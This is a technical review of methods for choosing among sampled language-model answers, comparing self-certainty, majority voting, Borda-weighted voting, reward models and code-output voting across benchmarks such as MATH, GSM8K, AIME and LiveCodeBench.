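The vote also gained more from extra samples. On MATH, going from 8 samples to 64 added 4.8 points to the vote and 2.1 to self-certainty, so the gap between them grew from 4.0 points to 6.7. The gap also grew on LiveBench-Math and CRUXEval-O but stayed at 2.1 points on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues found that extra samples helped self-certainty most on the harder levels of MATH. This is probably because most responses to easy questions are already right.

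When a program can match the answers, a vote over a few responses is more accurate than picking the most self-certain of many. It also takes less computation, because most of the computation goes into generating the responses. A vote over 8 responses was more accurate than the most self-certain of 64 on MATH (58.60% against 56.70%), GSM8K (89.42% against 88.90%) and CRUXEval-O (47.58% against 45.83%). On LiveBench-Math, a vote over 8 beat the most self-certain of 32.

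Kang and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty does worse than the vote on these datasets, but they don't think this makes it an inferior measure. The vote uses final answers and self-certainty uses next-token distributions, so they expect the two to work better together. They test this by weighting votes by self-certainty rank.

### Universal self-consistency

Kang and colleagues write that self-certainty consistently outperforms sampling, greedy decoding and perplexity, which is true of every row in the table. They don't include universal self-consistency, which did just as well on most of the datasets with eight samples. The two methods tied on GSM8K, and self-certainty trailed by 0.03 points on MATH and 0.21 on LiveBench-Math. Self-certainty was clearly ahead only on CRUXEval-O, by 1.6 points.

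With 64 samples, self-certainty was ahead of universal self-consistency by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 4.6 on CRUXEval-O. Most of that change came from universal self-consistency getting worse. On CRUXEval-O its accuracy fell below that of the first answer, even though Kang and colleagues substituted the first valid response whenever it chose one without an extractable answer. Self-certainty's main advantage over this method is therefore that it can handle large pools. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unusually bad at comparing 64 long responses in one prompt, so a stronger model could narrow the difference.

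### Reward models

The process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained for math. On GSM8K it scored far higher than every other method, with 95.15% at 64 samples against 88.90% for self-certainty, but using it means running a second model almost as large as the one that wrote the answers. On CRUXEval-O, which is outside math, it led self-certainty by only 2.8 points and scored below the vote.

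The outcome reward model, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama3.2-3B-RewardModel-FT, scored about one point higher than self-certainty on GSM8K but lower than the vote. On CRUXEval-O it did worse than taking the first answer, and increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 lowered its accuracy from 42.00% to 39.62%. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline with their grader, but only beyond about 400 samples.

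Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty improves with more samples much as reward models do. The rates of improvement were similar on GSM8K, where going from 8 to 64 samples raised accuracy by 1.6 points for self-certainty, 1.7 for the process model and 1.3 for the outcome model. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty gained only 0.5 points and the process model 1.1. Even on GSM8K, self-certainty was six points less accurate than the process model.

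### A reasoning model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes fairly short solutions. To see whether the results hold for models that reason at length, Kang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its larger reasoning model, R1. They ran a single trial on the level 3 questions of MATH, because the long responses take much more time to generate.

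| Method | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 81.17% | 81.43% | 81.43% |
| Self-certainty | 83.29% | 83.73% | 84.08% |
| Self-consistency | 83.64% | 86.47% | 87.62% |

With four samples, the vote led self-certainty by 0.35 points, which could be chance because there was only one trial. Increasing the samples from four to 64 raised self-certainty's score by 0.8 points and the vote's by 4.0. The final gap of 3.5 points is about 40 of the 1,131 questions, so it is unlikely to be chance.

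### The distance to the oracle

An oracle that picks a correct response whenever the pool contains one would do far better than any of these methods. Kang and colleagues show its accuracy only in a plot, where it reaches about 90% on MATH and 80% on CRUXEval-O with 64 samples, roughly 30 points above self-certainty on both. So on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote at least one correct response to most of the questions that self-certainty got wrong.

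The vote leaves a gap of 25 points or more on MATH as well, so self-certainty isn't unusual in leaving one. Trained verifiers don't close the gap either. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) tested small ones on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the best selection strategy still fell short of the oracle.

### Tests on other models

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five newer reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models from Google's Gemma 4 family. They took questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school math students, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each model and question, they stored 1,024 responses and drew 128 different sets of 256 from them. Averaging over these sets gives much steadier results than a single run.

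| Method, 256 traces per question | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest self-certainty | 80.94% | 71.53% | 69.07% | 73.85% |
| Majority vote | 83.41% | 81.40% | 71.32% | 78.71% |

The average gap is 4.9 points, but it depends heavily on AIME 2025, where it is almost 10. Each AIME edition has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions per model. The average weights each dataset equally, although GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and weighting each question equally would reduce the gap to about 3.2 points. Voting is ahead on all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues report that a vote over 32 traces averages 78.27%, well above the average for picking the most self-certain of 256 traces.

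These figures don't include the accuracy of a single random response, so they show that self-certainty is less accurate than voting on these models, but not how much it improves on picking a response at random.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) ran the other replication on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Their paper, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, used self-certainty as a baseline for their own sampling method. They tested it on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects with up to ten options per question.

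| Method | GSM8K, N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | MMLU-Pro, N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest self-certainty | 20.09% | 23.81% | 28.73% | 14.42% | 15.13% | 13.48% |
| Majority vote, temperature 1 | 19.26% | 25.32% | 31.61% | 13.61% | 15.15% | 16.24% |

With two samples, self-certainty was slightly more accurate than voting on both datasets. Voting can't help in this one case, because two different answers always tie. With eight samples, voting was more accurate on both, and self-certainty was less accurate on MMLU-Pro than with two. Guessing would score above 10% on MMLU-Pro, so this model can reliably answer few of its questions, and its results there are weak evidence about stronger models.

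Li and colleagues' main comparison lists self-certainty at 32.22% on GSM8K with eight samples, higher than a plain vote. That figure comes from a rank-weighted vote, using the best of several settings they tried, rather than from picking the most self-certain answer. Temperature made a bigger difference than either method, with a plain vote at temperature 0.6 reaching 41.32%.

### Why the highest score is fragile

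When the highest score wins, a single trace with a wrong answer and an unusually high score is enough to decide the result, whereas it would count only once in a vote. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a trace, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected with their grader.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time, and every correct trace has a self-certainty of 17. Another 38% of its traces are wrong and score 16, and the last 2% are wrong and score 18. To make things as hard as possible for the vote, suppose all the wrong traces give the same answer. The highest-scoring trace is correct if the pool contains no trace that scores 18 and at least one that scores 17, which has a probability of

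$$0.98^N - 0.38^N$$

The first term is the chance that no trace in the pool scores 18, and the second removes the cases where every trace scores 16. The table compares this with a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Highest score is correct | Vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 65% |
| 8 | 85% | 71% |
| 16 | 72% | 79% |
| 64 | 27% | 95% |

At first, extra samples improve picking the highest-scoring answer more than they improve voting, because the pool soon contains a correct trace and probably no outlier. As the pool grows further, outliers increasingly determine which answer is picked. With 64 samples, the pool contains at least one outlier 73% of the time.

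The score in this example has an AUROC of 0.95, which is very good by this usual measure and means that a correct trace outscores 38 of every 40 wrong ones. But with a large pool, best-of-N depends almost entirely on the traces with the highest scores. If those traces were correct, more samples would keep helping.

On the glasses question, the wrong answer of 12.50 was selected with a score of 17.13. Kang and colleagues' appendix includes another response, which gives the correct answer, 64, and scores 17.81. Adding that one response to the pool would change the selected answer from wrong to right.

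Kang and colleagues say that samples with artificially high confidence can distort the selection, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their average results don't show the collapse in the example. Picking the most self-certain answer became more accurate with more samples on all four datasets, up to the largest pools they tested, so the extra samples corrected more choices than they spoiled. Outliers may explain why accuracy rose so slowly.

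A simpler explanation is that self-certainty may also be weak at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same question. In the example, choosing by a completely uninformative score would give 60% accuracy however many samples there were, even with no outliers, while the vote's accuracy rose to 95%. Both problems probably contribute, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

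If weak ranking is part of the problem, a better score should narrow the gap, and some evidence suggests it can. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) picked the response with the lowest entropy near its end and roughly matched self-consistency over seven datasets. *Beyond Logits* scores responses by how the model's internal representations change as it writes. One version, using far fewer samples, nearly matched majority voting on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH.

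Reward models have the same trouble with outliers. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites 2022 measurements by Gao and colleagues of how best-of-N over-optimizes an imperfect reward as N grows, increasingly picking responses that exploit the reward's errors. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) found that the answer from best-of-N with a reward model can remain partly random even with a very large pool. Its remedy is to draw many smaller pools from the samples already generated, pick the highest-scoring response in each, and return the most common answer among them. In the example above, the best of four is correct 90% of the time, so the most common winner among many pools of four would almost always be correct. This works only if the right answer is the most likely winner in a small pool.

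Voting filters out rare errors but not common ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of self-consistency on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. On the remaining questions, its accuracy falls to zero, even if the samples almost certainly include a correct response.

Picking the highest score could help most on those questions. Suppose the model in the example is right only 40% of the time, with 58% of its traces wrong and scoring 16, and the same 2% wrong and scoring 18. A vote over eight samples is then correct 29% of the time and a vote over 64 only 5%, while the most self-certain of eight is correct 84% of the time. Real benchmarks contain questions of both kinds, but on every dataset that Kang and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues tested, voting alone got more questions right than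 picking the highest score alone did, counting only the questions where one method was right and the other wrong.

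## Using self-certainty to weight votes

Kang and colleagues hold a vote in which more self-certain responses get more weight. Unlike a plain majority vote or picking the single most self-certain response, this method uses both how many responses agree and how certain the model was. It usually gets more questions right than a plain majority vote, but mostly by less than one percentage point. When there are few responses to choose from, nearly all of the gain seems to come from breaking ties.

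### Borda voting

Their method, Borda voting, ranks the $N$ responses to a question from most to least self-certain. The response at rank $r$ gets a weight of

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

and the answer whose responses have the largest total weight wins. With eight responses and $p = 1$, the weights run from 8 for the most self-certain response down to 1.

The exponent $p$ controls how much rank matters. At $p = 0$ every weight is 1, so the method is a plain majority vote. As $p$ grows, the top response eventually outweighs all the others combined, and the method becomes best-of-N. With six responses this happens just above $p = 3$, but with 64 responses $p$ has to be more than 43.

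The name comes from the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks the candidates. Here, self-certainty provides the only ranking, and each response votes for a single answer. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't use self-certainty, but it is closer to the election method because the model ranks several answers in each response.

Kang and colleagues use ranks because weights based on raw scores depend on the scale of the scores. For example, adding $\log V$ to every score changes the ratios between them but not their order. Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. At $p = 1$, the top response among 64 counts only about twice as much as an average one, however high its score. But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, so a clear lead counts the same as a negligible one.

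### The glasses question again

The six responses to the glasses question show how Borda voting can pick the correct answer when both majority voting and choosing the most self-certain response fail. The most self-certain response gives 12.50, the next two give the correct answer, 64, and the last three give 50. At $p = 1$, their weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 12.50 gets 6, 64 gets 5 + 4 = 9, and 50 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

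Whether this works depends on $p$:

| $p$ | Total for 12.50 | Total for 64 | Total for 50 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| 2 | 36 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12.50 |

The correct answer wins only if $p$ is between about 0.47 and 2.49. For pools of up to 16 responses, Kang and colleagues recommend $p = 0.3$, with which a wrong answer would win here.

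### Averaging and adding up the scores

Two simpler methods are to average or add up the scores of the responses behind each answer, then return the answer with the highest result. Both get the glasses question wrong. The averages are 17.13 for the answer 12.50, 16.65 for 64 and 16.07 for 50, so averaging picks 12.50, which only one response gave. The sums are 17.13, 33.30 and 48.21, so adding picks 50, the most common answer.

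Kang and colleagues compared these methods on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| Highest average score | 46.92% | 32.94% |
| Highest total score | 59.06% | 63.51% |
| Borda voting, $p = 0.5$ | 59.08% | 63.71% |
| Borda voting, $p = 1.2$ | 58.86% | 64.10% |

With 64 samples, averaging is far worse than taking the first answer, which scores 49.09%. An answer's average score doesn't reflect how many responses gave it. If 40 responses agree, their average will be close to the model's typical score for that question. An answer that appears only once can have any score, and among many such answers, one will probably score above that. Extra samples add more one-off answers, which is presumably why accuracy falls from 46.92% to 32.94%.

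Averaging is also much less accurate than picking the most self-certain response, which reaches 56.70% accuracy with 64 samples. Suppose 40 responses give the correct answer. Their self-certainty averages 17, and one of them has the highest in the pool, 18. Picking the most self-certain response gets this question right, but averaging gets it wrong if a wrong answer appears only once, with a self-certainty of 17.2.

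Adding the scores barely changes the majority vote because the scores for one question are so similar. On the glasses question, the highest score is only 8% above the lowest. With weights that close, even 12 responses can't outvote 13, so in a pool of eight the sum can do little more than break ties.

At N = 8 the sum nevertheless gained 0.46 points over the plain vote, and the better Borda setting gained 0.48. The gap between the two is one question out of MATH's 5,000. So with eight samples, nearly all of the improvement from Borda voting probably comes from breaking ties. Borda voting clearly does better than the sum only with larger pools.

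### How much Borda voting gains

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all four datasets.

| Dataset and pool size | Majority vote | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 1.2$ | $p = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, N = 8 | 22.50 | 23.69 | 23.59 | 23.21 | 22.45 |
| LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | 26.25 | 26.47 | 26.36 | 26.69 | 26.41 |
| GSM8K, N = 8 | 89.42 | 89.57 | 89.51 | 89.51 | 89.13 |
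| GSM8K, N = 64 | 90.99 | 91.07 | 91.04 | 90.95 | 90.90 |
| MATH, N = 8 | 58.60 | 59.04 | 59.04 | 58.86 | 57.94 |
| MATH, N = 64 | 63.40 | 63.60 | 63.85 | 64.10 | 60.02 |
| CRUXEval-O, N = 8 | 47.58 | 47.94 | 47.85 | 47.93 | 47.25 |
| CRUXEval-O, N = 64 | 50.42 | 50.42 | 50.65 | 50.85 | 51.23 |

Even with the best $p$ in each row, the gain over a plain vote is below one point in seven of the eight rows. On GSM8K with 64 samples it is 0.08 points, or about one question. Still, $p = 0.7$ beats the vote in every row, and $p = 0.3$ never does worse. At $p = 2.0$, Borda voting scores below the vote on all four datasets with eight samples, although Kang and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms self-consistency "across various settings of p and N".

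Borda voting takes almost no extra computation, but at N = 8, sampling fewer than two additional responses would improve the plain vote by about as much. This estimate uses the average rate between 8 and 64 samples, where each doubling raised the plain vote's accuracy on MATH by about 1.6 points.

The gain also doesn't depend much on self-certainty. Kang and colleagues ran Borda voting with other confidence scores on level 5 of MATH, the hardest level. A plain vote got 37.99%. The best result with self-certainty was 39.43% and the best with Gini was 39.35%, a difference of one question out of 1,324. At $p = 0.5$, Gini and entropy both did better than self-certainty. Adding up length-adjusted probabilities for each answer, an older method from Wang and colleagues' self-consistency paper, got 38.75%. All of these figures come from a single trial.

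### Choosing p

On MATH, the best $p$ rose from 0.5 with eight samples to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for 16 samples or fewer and 1.2 for 32 or more, but warn that the best value depends on the model and task. They advise trying several values on a small part of the task's validation set if possible.

These two values give self-certainty very different amounts of influence. With eight responses and $p = 0.3$, the weights range only from 1 to 1.87. Three responses can't outvote the other five even if they hold the top three ranks, because their weights total 5.37 against 6.76. Self-certainty can then break ties and sometimes overturn a lead of one vote. With 64 responses and $p = 1.2$, 18 responses could outvote the other 46 if they held the top 18 ranks.

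The best values of $p$ come from the same test questions as the reported accuracies, so the best figure in each row is somewhat inflated. Using only the two recommended values gives an average gain of 0.46 points across the eight rows, but those recommendations are based on the same results. Kang and colleagues say that the best $p$ usually settles within a few hundred questions. But on 300 questions, a gain of 0.7 points is only about two more correct answers, so a validation set of that size could easily lead to the wrong choice of $p$.

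The table's MATH accuracy of 60.02% at $p = 2.0$ with 64 samples looks like a misprint. It is a drop of four points, while accuracy on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O either hardly changes or rises. Kang and colleagues also plot accuracy against $p$ for this setting, on an axis marked from 62.8% to 64.0%, where 60.02% wouldn't fit. Their average for $p = 2.0$ includes this figure, so it may also be too low.

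### Borda voting on other models

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on level 3 of MATH, Borda voting with the best $p$ beat the plain vote by 1.15 points with four samples, 0.53 with 16 and 0.44 with 64. These gains amount to 13, six and five questions, again from a single trial. The largest came with four samples and $p = 0.3$, where the weights are so close that Borda voting can only break ties.

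Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit on newer models. With 256 traces per question, a rank-weighted vote using self-certainty averaged 79.63% over their five models and three benchmarks, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote. They obtained almost the same accuracy, 79.54%, while generating far fewer tokens, by weighting votes with certainty near the end of each response. But the AIME sets are so small that one more correct AIME answer from one model raises the overall average by 0.22 points, and four more would account for almost all of the 0.92-point gain over the plain vote.

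Li and colleagues tested five values of $p$ on the much weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On GSM8K with eight samples, the accuracies from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.9$ were 29.80%, 32.22%, 31.01%, 30.17% and 31.54%. Only the second beat a plain vote, which got 31.61%. On MMLU-Pro with eight samples, all five were below the plain vote's 16.24%, and the best got 14.68%.

These results appear noisy. With two responses, every positive $p$ gives the higher-ranked response the larger weight, so all five settings should return the same answers. Yet their accuracies on MMLU-Pro with two responses range from 14.11% to 14.51%, probably because each setting used fresh samples. If so, the 0.6-point gain on GSM8K could easily be due to chance, and the test is weak evidence either way.

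*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) used Borda voting with its own score, ReFeri, in place of self-certainty. The paper fixed $p$ at 1 to avoid having to tune it, and the method still improved on self-consistency, mainly on Llama models.

### Other confidence-weighted votes

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, ran the largest test of weighted voting, though without self-certainty. They give a response with confidence $c_i$ a weight of

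$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and return the answer with the highest total weight. This is the softmax again, now over responses instead of tokens. A very high temperature $T$ makes all the weights equal and gives a plain vote, while a very low one gives best-of-N, so $T$ does the opposite of $p$. Unlike ranks, these weights reflect the size of the gaps between scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score does, so each kind of score needs its own $T$. With self-certainty and $T = 1$, this formula would also pick 64 on the glasses question.

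The tests covered several confidence scores. Response probability is the exponential of the average log-probability. P(True) is the probability the model gives to 1 after a short appended prompt to rate its confidence as 0 or 1. Other scores were confidence ratings the model wrote out, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100.

The test covered nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and about 17,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question 30 times, and smaller pools were drawn at random from those responses, 500 times for each pool size. $T$ was chosen on a tenth of the data, separately for each model and score. With ten responses, weighting by P(True) improved accuracy over the plain vote by 1.1%, and weighting by response probability improved it by 0.8%. These are relative gains, so a 1.1% improvement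 on 60% accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points.

In the headline result, ten responses weighted by P(True) matched a plain vote over 18.6 responses on average, a 46% reduction. The reduction is this large even though weighting improves accuracy only slightly, because at these pool sizes it takes many extra responses to produce the same small gain.

Most of this gain also came from ties. Using P(True) only to break ties gained 1.3% with five responses and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for the full method. Picking the single response with the highest P(True) lost 4.5% with ten. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes the difference to errors cancelling out in a weighted vote but not when a single response is picked.

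*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern with models trained to state their confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a plain vote over 16 samples scored 78.59%, a weighted vote 79.05%, and the most confident response 77.75%. An oracle would have scored 87.19%, so weighting closed about a twentieth of the gap between the plain vote and the oracle.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a much larger gain from weighting votes by how confidence changes during a trace. This method beat majority voting by 5.4% on average. It also beat a vote weighted by each trace's average confidence, a method from Fu and colleagues' *Deep Think with Confidence*, by 4.8%. This implies that average confidence, which is close to self-certainty, gained only about 0.6% over majority voting. The new method's improvement was largest on AIME 2025,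 one of the small AIME sets.

A different approach uses the model's probabilities to estimate more accurately how often the model would give each answer. A vote over a few samples estimates this only roughly, and it improves slowly with more samples. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines voting with the model's probabilities for the traces behind each answer, so that the estimate improves faster. That advantage shrinks in some cases, so the method first discards low-probability traces. Like a vote, it should still fail on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

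### Why a good score may not change the vote

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a perfect ranking doesn't change the result of a weighted vote. Four of five responses share the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth is correct and scores 2. The correct response ranks first, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. It would also win if the correct response ranked last. The accuracy of a weighted vote is therefore a poor measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

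Borda voting has the same limit. At $p = 1$, the correct response gets 5 votes and the four wrong ones get 10 in total. The correct answer wins only if $p$ is above about 2.4, far higher than the recommended 0.3.

For $p = 1$ there is an exact rule. Suppose $c$ responses give the correct answer, $w$ responses all give the same wrong one, and the score's AUROC on that question is $A$. The average rank of a group depends only on how often its members outscore the other group, so the correct answer wins when

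$$c\,w\,(2A - 1) > \frac{w(w+1) - c(c+1)}{2}$$

An uninformative score has $A = 0.5$, so the left side is zero and the majority wins. If the vote is 5 to 3 against the correct answer, the score needs an AUROC above 0.8 to reverse it. A weak score can reverse only a close vote. In a pool of 64, an AUROC of 0.6 is enough to reverse a vote of 35 to 29, but not one of 36 to 28.

The effect of weighting also depends on whether the wrong responses agree. If the four wrong responses in Zhou and colleagues' example had all given different answers, the plain vote would have been a five-way tie, and any weighting that favored the correct response would have made its answer win.

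### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers agree. The measure is the chance that two wrong responses to the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If $n$ responses are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

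On the glasses question, three of the four wrong responses give 50 and one gives 12.50, so $C$ is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

The main comparison runs Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without a written chain of reasoning. Each model is otherwise unchanged, so differences in training or size can't explain the results. Althoubi sampled eight responses to each of 1,171 questions. The table gives the average chance that two wrong answers match.

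| Benchmark | 8B, with reasoning | 8B, without | 32B, with reasoning | 32B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
| AIME | 26% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| AMC | 25% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 60% | 77% | 59% |

AMC is another set of math competition questions. Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 points. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without.

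A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the questions it still gets wrong are different and probably harder. Because this could explain the increase, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong responses in both modes. The increase remained, at about 12 points, in all nine comparisons with enough questions. Many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing alone, so the evidence is mainly that all nine are increases.

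Overall, this didn't make voting less useful for reasoning models. On MATH-500, a vote over eight responses corrected about a quarter of the errors left by a single response, whether or not the model reasons. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning also makes responses right more often. Averaged over the two Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, it cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the responses were right from 37% to 14%. The model loses some votes because its errors agree, but the distribution of its errors affects the result on far fewer questions.

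Weighting votes can improve on simple majority voting for only some questions. On most questions the correct answer already has a majority, and on many of the others too many responses agree on a wrong answer for any reasonable weights to overcome.

### The test of 280 combinations

Althoubi then tested whether weighting votes by confidence could improve on a plain majority vote. The test covered 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks. The models were two Olmo-3 models, two Gemma-3 models and two Qwen3 models, with each Qwen3 model counted twice because it was tested in two modes. No combination was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Across all methods, models and questions, the weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time.

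Self-certainty was not among the seven methods. Six of them weight responses by a single signal:

- a probe, which predicts correctness from the model's internal state
- entropy at the answer tokens
- log-probability
- response length
- agreement with the other responses
- the number of hedging words, such as "maybe"

The remaining method combines all six, with coefficients fitted on MATH-500. Entropy and log-probability are the closest to self-certainty, but self-certainty covers the whole response and gives most of its weight to very unlikely tokens. The result therefore doesn't directly show that Borda voting with self-certainty fails. Althoubi also notes that the test doesn't cover methods that discard low-confidence responses before voting.

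Weighting by the agreement signal could hardly have changed a vote. If each response's weight is the share of responses with the same answer, an answer with $n_a$ votes gets a total proportional to $n_a^2$, so the answer with the most votes still wins. Without that signal, the weighted and plain votes still agreed in about 98.2% of cases.

In the fitted combination, a higher log-probability at the answer counted against a response for all four models that reason, but in favor of it for three of the four that don't. Turning reasoning on reversed the sign for Qwen3-8B. These coefficients adjust for the other five signals, so they don't show how log-probability would perform alone, but they suggest that a weight chosen for one model could make results worse on another.

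Althoubi concludes that confidence weighting doesn't recover what voting misses, but the data are also compatible with a small gain. The weighted and plain votes differed in 1,010 of 65,576 cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those, weighting got about 127 more cases right overall, a gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. A split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance if the cases were independent, but they aren't, because the same question can appear several times. The weighted vote's share also fell from 58.9% to 56.3% as Althoubi added models to the study.

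A gain of this size had almost no chance of passing the test. The Holm–Bonferroni correction requires the smallest of the 280 p-values to be below about 0.0002. In an exact test that counts only the questions on which the two votes differ, this takes at least 13 such questions, all favoring the weighted vote. The average combination had fewer than four. Althoubi acknowledges that this makes the tests conservative. The small number of differing questions also explains why only five combinations had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction, when 14 would be expected by chance.

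The positive and negative results therefore differ less than they appear to. Kang and colleagues gained 0.44 points on MATH with eight samples, which would be about two of the 500 questions in MATH-500. Tuning may explain part of the remaining difference, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the gain from P(True) with ten responses fell from 1.1% to 0.8% without a tuned temperature. But the number of questions probably matters more. If the weighted and unweighted votes differ on 1.8% of questions and the weighted vote is right on 56.3% of those, a single test needs roughly 27,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 model-question pairs, while the largest benchmark in Althoubi's test has 500 questions.

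## Tasks where answers cannot be counted

When every response is different, a majority vote does no better than picking one at random. Borda voting with any positive $p$ picks the top-ranked response, which is simply the most self-certain one.

Matching answers usually cannot be counted when the answers are programs, since correct programs can use different variable names, loops or algorithms. Every attempted proof ends with the statement to be proved, so a vote on the conclusion is always unanimous. Voting on the full text produces a tie because each proof is written differently. Two good essays on the same question may reach different conclusions.

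Counting can fail on short answers too. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an example from GPQA about a particle in a magnetic field. Six of ten responses from Gemma2-9B gave the correct frequency, $\gamma B$, but no two wrote it identically. Some spelled out "gamma", and others added remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". Counting exact matches produced a ten-way tie.

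### The LiveCodeBench test

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 18.14 | 52.12 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.12 | 52.12 |
| Universal self-consistency, N = 8 | 18.99 | 54.48 |
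| Self-certainty, N = 8 | 21.21 | 54.74 |
| Self-certainty, N = 64 | 21.90 | 55.43 |

With 8 samples, choosing an answer by self-certainty beat choosing one at random by 3.1 points on the Llama model and 2.6 on the Qwen model. Increasing the number of samples to 64 added only 0.69 points on each.

Universal self-consistency, which has the model choose among its own responses, scored 2.2 points below self-certainty on the smaller model and 0.26 points below it on the larger one at equal N, a difference of about one problem in 400. Kang and colleagues think the smaller model is poor at recognizing consistency between programs. In one of their examples, it compares the answers to a math question before choosing, but for a programming problem it picks the first response without any reasoning. If they are right, self-certainty may have no advantage over universal self-consistency on stronger models.

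The LiveCodeBench comparison doesn't include perplexity, entropy or a reward model, so it doesn't show whether self-certainty is the best confidence score for choosing programs. Kang and colleagues also say that self-certainty generalizes to "open-ended" tasks, but they test this only on code, using LiveCodeBench.

### Running the programs

Programs that look different can still behave the same way, so another option is to run them and compare their outputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run every sampled program on the same inputs and discard any that crash or time out. They give each remaining program a point whenever its output on an input matches another program's, and return the program with the most points. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. A program that disagrees with the other programs on one unusual input can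 still earn points on the rest.

On LiveCodeBench, a single response from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was correct 30.8% of the time. Choosing among 64 responses by the outputs of their code raised this to 41.2%. Always choosing a correct response when there was one would have reached 48.9%, so the method achieved more than half of the possible gain. Kang and colleagues got a much smaller gain from self-certainty, but they used different models. Launer and colleagues also used the benchmark's own test inputs, which someone with a new problem wouldn't have.

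Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, had a model write the inputs by first listing kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and then producing examples of each. They tested three Gemini models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. For one model on HumanEval+, the best accuracy was 97.9% with these inputs and 86.6% with only the examples in the problem statement. For any set of inputs, three rules for combining the outputs gave accuracies within 1.4 points of each other.

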